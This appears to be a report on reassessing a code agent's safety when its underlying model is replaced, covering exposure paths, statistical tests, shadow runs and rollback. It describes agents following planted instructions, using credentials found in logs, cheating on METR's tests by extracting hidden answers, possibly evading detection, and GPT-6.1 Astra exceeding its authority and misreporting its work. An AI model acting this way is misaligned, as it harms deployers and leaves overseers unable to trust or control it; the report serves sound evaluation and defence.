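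A company should reassess its deployment whether the new model's safeguards are looser or stricter. A looser filter may allow requests that the old one blocked, and a stricter one may send more requests to a fallback model that nobody has tested in the deployment. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those of Fable 5. A company that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would therefore also use the fallback model much less often.

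A price cut doesn't change the probability that each attempt succeeds, but it can raise the chance of at least one success by allowing more attempts. Suppose the company gives its agent a fixed monthly budget and the price falls by three quarters, so the agent runs 80 sessions instead of 20. If path B succeeds in one session in 1,000 and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 2% to about 8%. The company can recalculate this without retesting the model. Higher speed has the same effect when working hours, not money, limit the number of sessions. Opus 5 has the same base price as Opus 4.8 and offers a faster mode at twice that price, so a company could increase the number of attempts by changing one setting.

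New public evidence appears constantly, but most of it won't concern a given deployment. Staff can ask whether a report covers the model in the manifest, or a closely related one, and whether it contradicts an assumption the approval depends on. OpenAI's finding that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol would matter to the code agent because of path B, while a report that a model gives poor medical advice would not. When the evidence is serious and testing will take weeks, the company can remove the affected permission before testing and restore it if the tests go well.

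### Models that learn while they work

In current deployments, a model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. Notes from earlier sessions can change what an agent does without changing the model, and the company can read or delete the notes. In *continual learning*, a model's weights change as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this still far off at scale for frontier models.

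Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users occasionally object when the assistant refuses a security question, and some of them have a legitimate reason. The assistant may gradually learn to give in, even though nobody attacked it and no developer released a new version. The earlier tests of its refusals would then describe the model as it was before it changed.

The initiative suggests *drift bounds*, which would limit how far a deployed model may move from its tested state before it must be tested again, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed them. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a small change in the weights might produce a large change in one rare action. The model can also learn from the tests, so the company should run them on a copy that doesn't.

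The AI Act is more permissive about planned changes to a learning system than about unplanned model updates. It does not treat a change to a learning system as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the technical file. This exception makes sense if the provider set limits and checks that the model stays within them. If the provider only wrote that the system would keep learning, the exception would cover the changes that make old test results invalid.

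### When releases come too often for full review

A practical objection to any trigger list is that models change faster than companies can review them. The example manifest for the old model contains 700 test runs. A company that adopted a new model every eight weeks, the interval between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, would need about 4,500 runs a year for one agent. A company with fifty agents would need more than 200,000, and people would have to check at least some of the results.

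Slow review can also weaken security. FedRAMP used to require cloud providers to ask permission before making significant changes, and its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest incentives to create separate government versions of cloud services. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting providers adopt a notification process instead. A company that keeps an old model while it waits for a review may have a similar problem. In the invented example for path A, the old model follows planted instructions in 30% of attempts and the new one in 1%, so delaying the replacement leaves the agent easier to manipulate for longer.

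FedRAMP's solution only partly suits agents. Notifying customers after a change works when the provider understands what it changed and can reverse it if a customer objects. But if a new model posts private code on a public tracker on its first day, a notice ten business days later comes too late to prevent the leak. Notification is reasonable for changes that can't create a path to serious harm, and the company has to decide in advance which changes those are.

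The FDA's approach fits better, because much of the work takes place before the release. For the code agent, the company could write a short change plan covering new snapshots from the same model family in the same harness. The plan would specify the tests, how many failures are acceptable, and who decides when a result is close to the limit. A snapshot that passed could go into use without a new approval meeting. A model from another developer, or one with a much larger reasoning budget, would fall outside the plan and need a fuller review.

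The company can also reduce testing by relying less on the model. For example, if it strips credentials from the logs, path B needs no test. Agents with the same harness and similar permissions can share some test results, but each needs its own tests where its data or tools differ. The fifty agents might then need only a few sets of tests.

The company also doesn't have to adopt every release. If it pins a snapshot and changes models twice a year, the code agent's 700 runs per change add up to 1,400 a year instead of 4,500. It should still adopt a release early if the new model is much harder to manipulate or the provider is about to retire the old one. It also has to keep watching for public evidence about the pinned model, since more of that model's weaknesses will become known over time.

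Some companies can't pin a version, because the provider offers only an alias or the agent is part of a product that sets its own model. A change plan then helps little, because the company may not learn of a swap until the agent has run on the new model for days. The company should give such an agent only the permissions it would give any model that might appear under that name, including a skilled one that ignores its instructions. For the code agent, that would mean removing credentials from the logs and continuing to require a person's approval for every public post.

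## Comparing the old and new capability envelopes

Once a change has triggered a reassessment, the company has to find out whether the new model's capability envelope is larger or smaller than the old model's. The new envelope is smaller only if the new model completes every exposure path at most as often as the old one. Often neither envelope is smaller, because the new model completes some paths less often and others more often. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked like this is a *partial order*.

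A single score hides which paths each model can complete. Suppose the company runs each model 130 times: 60 times on path A, 60 on path B and 10 on path C. The old model completes path A 12 times and never completes the others. The new model completes path A three times and path B nine times, but never completes path C. Both models score 12 out of 130, although the swap has opened a new way to lose private data. Weighting the paths by harm would give different totals, but which model looked safer would then depend on the weights, and the total still wouldn't show which permission to change.

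OpenAI's move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra had mixed results. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, including over longer sessions. But Astra carried out unrequested attacks far more often than Sol in AISI's simulations. The change would be an improvement for a company worried about users misusing its agent, but not for one worried about what the agent does unasked, which would see a decline. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing. These retests can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but not whether new ones have appeared.

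Developers often compare models at a more general level. The Frontier Model Forum describes *relative capability assessments*, which compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already evaluated. METR used similar reasoning when it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated AI research and rogue replication. It estimated that the model could complete 162-minute tasks half the time, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That estimate may be precise enough to rule out a distant threat, but the interval is far too wide to tell two similar models apart on one exposure path.

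The Frontier Model Forum also describes *threat simulation assessments*, in which testers act out a large part of a threat scenario from end to end. These are expensive for biological weapons but much more practical for the code agent, because each exposure path has only a few steps and the company already owns the environment.

### Setting up the comparison

The paths to test are those in the manifest whose approval depends on a limit of the model. For the code agent, these are paths B and C. The company also tests path A because it hopes to stop checking every public post by hand. If a tool or a network rule closes a path for every model, testers only need to confirm that the control still works. The list will miss paths nobody has thought of, so testers should also run some ordinary repairs and record anything the new model does that the old one never did.

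For each path, testers build a safe test in a copy of the deployment. The copy has the same harness, tools and permissions, but it contains invented private data, a dummy credential and a dummy service that accepts the credential. If each invented file contains a unique marker, testers can recognise its text wherever it turns up. They should check that the copy has no route to the outside, since Anthropic's misconfigured tests had one. Before the first run, they write down what counts as completing the path, preferably an entry in the dummy service's own records.

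Testers then run both models with the same harness, budget and safeguards. They have to rerun the old model even though the manifest contains its results, because somebody may have changed the harness or the tools since those tests. If the old model now behaves very differently from its record, something other than the model has changed. Testers should alternate between the models so that an outage or an unannounced update at the provider affects both, and whoever scores the runs shouldn't know which model produced them. Testers should also vary the wording of the tasks, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

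If the provider changes its filters along with the model, the company should test the new model with the new filters and note in the manifest that both changed at once.

In a second condition, testers try to elicit the new model's best performance. They give it better prompts and a larger budget, and in tests of ability they tell it outright to complete the path. The company's engineers wrote the harness and its instructions around the old model's habits, so a comparison under those instructions may understate what the new model can do, and the engineers will keep adjusting the harness after the swap. The matched comparison estimates what changes on the first day, while the second condition estimates how much of the path the new model might be able to complete later. Subtracting the old model's matched result from the new model's best result would mix the effect of the model with the effect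 of the testers' extra effort.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. For a deployer, that means the team that wants the new model because it writes better code should not decide whether a borderline run counts.

### What a given number of runs can show

Testers will often see no successes at all. If a model completes a path with probability p on each independent run, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

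p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 0 successes in 10 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%. After 0 in 60, it is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the limit, giving 30% and 5%. Testers need at least 59 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5%.

When some runs succeed, an *exact interval* contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the count. It is called exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for small counts. For 12 successes in 60 runs, the observed rate is 20% and the 95% interval runs from 11% to 32%.

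To compare two models, testers can use *Fisher's exact test*. For example, AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. If the checkpoint made no difference, and the nine successes were equally likely to fall on any of the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. This probability, the *p-value*, is far too high for testers to conclude that the checkpoints differ, but it doesn't show that they are the same. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each checkpoint would need about 50 attempts to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

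Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is less reliable than testing the difference directly. On path A, the old model succeeded in 12 of 60 runs, an interval of 11% to 32%, and the new model succeeded in 3 of 60, an interval of 1% to 14%. The intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is fairly good evidence of a difference.

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by giving both models the same 60 scenarios. *McNemar's test* counts only the scenarios in which one model succeeded and the other failed, because the rest don't help to separate them. If the three texts that misled the new model were among the 12 that misled the old one, nine texts misled only the old model and none misled only the new one. If both models were equally likely to be misled, all nine differences would point the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004.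 If no text misled both models, the split would be 12 to 3 and the p-value about 0.035. The totals are the same in both cases, so testers should keep both models' results for each scenario.

Because repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results, testers who repeat scenarios should calculate each model's success rate per scenario and compare the rates with a *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. This test ranks the differences between the two models' rates by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same model.

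Testing many paths also produces false alarms. With 20 paths and two identical models, the chance that at least one path shows a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 64%. The *Holm–Bonferroni correction* sets stricter limits. With three paths, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05. But stricter limits make it easier to miss a path that has really opened. To find out whether a swap is dangerous, it is better to investigate every suspicious path and repeat its test with new scenarios. The correction is more useful when the company wants to claim an improvement and remove a safeguard because of it.

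### The code agent's results

The company sets a threshold of 5% per session before testing. A path is open if its whole interval lies above 5% and closed if its whole interval lies below. The company treats any other path as unresolved and assumes it is open. The following counts are invented and come from the matched condition. Where a model had no successes, the table gives the 95% upper limit.

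| Path | Old model | New model | Fisher's p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows planted text and tries to post private code | 12 of 60 (11% to 32%) | 3 of 60 (1% to 14%) | 0.025 | Narrows, but isn't closed |
| B: uses a credential from the log | 0 of 60 (up to 4.9%) | 9 of 60 (7% to 27%) | 0.003 | Opens |
| C: exploits a flaw in the registry | 0 of 10 (up to 26%) | 0 of 10 (up to 26%) | 1 | Unresolved for both |

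The result for path B is the clearest. The old model's upper limit is just below the threshold, and the new model's whole interval is above it. If the 300 earlier runs in the manifest took place under the same conditions, the company can add them to the old model's record, which lowers its upper limit from 4.9% to about 0.8%. The new model's observed rate of 15% is close to the 18% in the earlier calculation for path B. Suppose that in the second condition, where testers tell the new model to use the credential, it reaches the private data in 27 of 60 runs, or 45%. Path B's rate would then be as low as 15% because of the new model's propensity, and a change in the model's instructions could easily raise it.

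Path A has improved, but the result is barely significant. The p-value is 0.0246 before rounding, and the Holm–Bonferroni limit for the second of three results is 0.025. A fourth success by the new model would have pushed the p-value past that limit. The new model's interval also includes the 5% threshold. Testers can say that the new model is probably harder to mislead than the old one, but they can't say that it is hard enough.

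Each run of Path C takes a whole night in this example, so there are only ten runs per model. Zero successes for both models don't show that they are equally capable on this path, because a model with a 10% chance of success per run would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

### Deciding what counts as a success

The counts also depend on how testers score a run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Its tests included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted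 hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The longest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the shortest, though all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Transformer points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual scoring rule. A company that compared models by this score could therefore change their ranking just by changing the rule.

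Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model does honest work. A company concerned about exposure paths, however, often needs to measure the cheating itself. If the code agent repairs a build by using a credential from the log, it has completed both the repair and path B. Testers should therefore record separately for every run whether the model finished the task and whether it went outside its instructions. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated is the worst choice, because they are the most relevant. In METR's case, excluding them also removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

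METR adds that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If testers rewrote the instructions after testing the old model and before testing the new one, they could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the models.

None of METR's three figures was reliable, so it used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Similarly, the company with the code agent could use the developer's results for path C until it has enough runs of its own.

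METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The fall from 12 successes to 3 on path A raises the same doubt, because the new model may have recognised the test.

If both models succeed in all 60 runs of a test, the test can't distinguish between their abilities. METR's suite has this weakness at the upper end, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers usually respond with harder versions of the test. A perfect score matters less when the test covers a single exposure path, because if the old model already completed the path every time, the approval cannot have rested on its inability to do so. It is a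 serious problem in the general tests that a company uses as an early warning, because the next model could be far more able and get the same score.

### From verdicts to decisions

The company can respond to each verdict in four ways: accept the new model, restrict the agent's permissions, add a human approval, or keep the old model. The right response to an open path depends mainly on whether the agent needs the permission the path uses. The company can remove a permission the agent doesn't need. If the agent does need it, and the risky step is rare and easy to recognise, a person can approve that step each time. If the agent needs the permission all day and nobody could check every use, the remaining option is to keep the old model.

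Path B requires a restriction, so the company uses a tool to strip credentials from the logs and tests that tool instead of the model. Testers could plant 1,000 dummy credentials in varied formats and count how many get through. If none do, the tool misses fewer than 0.3% of such credentials, at 95% confidence. That result still applies whenever the model is replaced, but only to credentials in formats like those tested.

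On path A, the company had hoped to stop checking public posts. If the true success rate of planted texts against the new model is 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent texts succeeds. The company therefore keeps the approval step. To remove it, the company would need more runs, preferably ones in which the attacker can revise the text after a failure.

For path C, another 49 runs per model without a success would bring the upper limit below 5%. At one run a night, testing both models would take about three months. The company could decide sooner by letting the agent fetch packages only from a separate, read-only copy of the registry that holds nothing private and has no connection to other systems. A model that broke into the copy would gain very little.

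The company can therefore accept the new model with one permission reduced, one approval kept and one service isolated. Another company could reach a different decision from the same counts. If its agent worked only on public code, path A would expose nothing private and the approval step might not be worth keeping. If its agent needed the credentials in the logs, the company could not restrict access to them, and the old model might be the better choice for now.

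Keeping the old model is also risky, since in this example it is four times as likely as the new one to follow planted text. A company that keeps it should write down what would lead it to switch, such as a better test result or a tool that closes path B.

### Shadow runs and rollback

Tests in a copy of the deployment can miss problems that appear only with real work. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged way of introducing new versions that adds to such tests a period of observation and a way to return to the old version. Their system was a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate software module that developers can replace with a newer version.

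A new module has to pass four compatibility checks. The *interface* check tests whether the rest of the system can still call the module correctly. The *policy* check tests whether the existing rules still cover everything the module can do. The *behaviour* check compares the old and new versions' success, timing, retries, violations and anomalies. The *recovery* check tests whether the system can still stop the new version safely and return to the old one. After sandbox tests, the module enters a *shadow run*, in which it receives the same live inputs as the current version but controls nothing. It then goes into use under monitoring, and the system can roll it back.

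In one example, a new grasping module succeeds more often because it grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Each action still complies with the rules, but the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure depended on the skipped check. The example resembles a model swap in that reviewing individual permissions would reveal nothing wrong.

Qin and colleagues gave the system 24 deliberately faulty modules and 18 sound ones. The compatibility checks blocked 18 of the faulty modules and accepted all the sound ones. In a second experiment, they compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds and repeated the comparison with 15 random seeds.

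| Approach | Task success in the last round | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Use the staged process | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The shadow runs found 40% of the regressions detected before activation. The sandbox missed one type entirely, in which a module retried unstably under live timing. When Qin and colleagues disturbed modules already in use, for instance with sensor noise or delays, rollback succeeded about 80% of the time.

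The safety result is convincing within this simulation. The spread of the 60% figure fits nine of the 15 repetitions ending with an unsafe version in use, compared with none under the staged process. The path A example has the same nine-to-zero split, and the Wilcoxon test gives a similar p-value of 0.003.

The staged process raised task success by 1.9 points over never upgrading, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from immediate installation. Qin and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write that the staged process preserves most of the gain from upgrading. The difference between the two upgrade methods has a p-value of 0.094, and Qin and colleagues sensibly treat it as a probable loss in task success that their experiment was too small to confirm. They estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to confirm it.

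Stricter screening may have an even bigger drawback. In a test of three settings, from a simulation to a workspace shared with people, the process caught every faulty module, but a measure labelled "false accept rate" rose from 54% to 64% as the rules became stricter. Qin and colleagues define the measure as the share of faulty modules that get through, but they attribute the rise to the process rejecting more modules, including some sound ones. If the explanation is right and the definition is wrong, the process may have rejected more than half of the useful upgrades.

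Qin and colleagues designed most of the faults to violate one of the four checks, so these faults may also have been easier to find than real ones. They ran everything in simulation, and they mostly calculated the effect of removing individual stages from existing recordings instead of running the system without those stages. They argue that the four checks would also work for a new version of a whole AI model, but they did not test that. The 40% and 80% figures are therefore weak evidence of how a language-model agent would perform, though the sequence of stages is easier to apply to one.

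For the code agent, a shadow run would give the new model the same failed builds as the old one. The new model's branches would go to a scratch repository and its comments to a dummy tracker. The harness must also replace any real credentials in the logs, because a model that tried one would actually log in. Like the logged sessions that Zhao and colleagues studied, a shadow run is informative only up to the first step where the new model acts differently from the old one. Testers can then build a full test around that step in the copy.

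The recovery check is useful even without the rest of the process. Before the swap, the company should confirm that the provider still serves the old snapshot and that the old model works with the current harness. It should also decide which credentials to replace and which of the new model's notes to delete after a rollback. These measures cannot recall private code that the agent has already posted, so the human approval on path A must stay in place during the trial.

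### A new model that OpenAI declined to release

In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, with its predecessor and kept the predecessor as its public product. The company confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the release, according to Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo in *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI scrapped over safety concerns, was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often exceeded its authority. For example, it would continue without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that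 might be unsafe.

The new model would have looked better on a test of ability alone. Reviewing its permissions would not have revealed the problem either, because going ahead without asking reflects the model's propensity. In the code agent's deployment, the same two changes would make path B more likely and the agent's own reports less useful for detecting it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work, in a statement that AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) also quotes. The statement contains no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether a deployer with strict permissions could have used the model safely. Jain also said OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, so its decision not to release the model publicly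 doesn't necessarily rule out every narrower use.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Deployers face the same trade-off when comparing two models. A code agent that stops at the first refusal will do well on path B but leave many builds broken, while a more persistent one will repair more builds but may try more credentials. Testers should therefore count completed repairs and unauthorised steps in the same sessions. If the new model's extra repairs come mostly from sessions where it also exceeded its authority, the improvement will shrink once the company restricts the agent's permissions.
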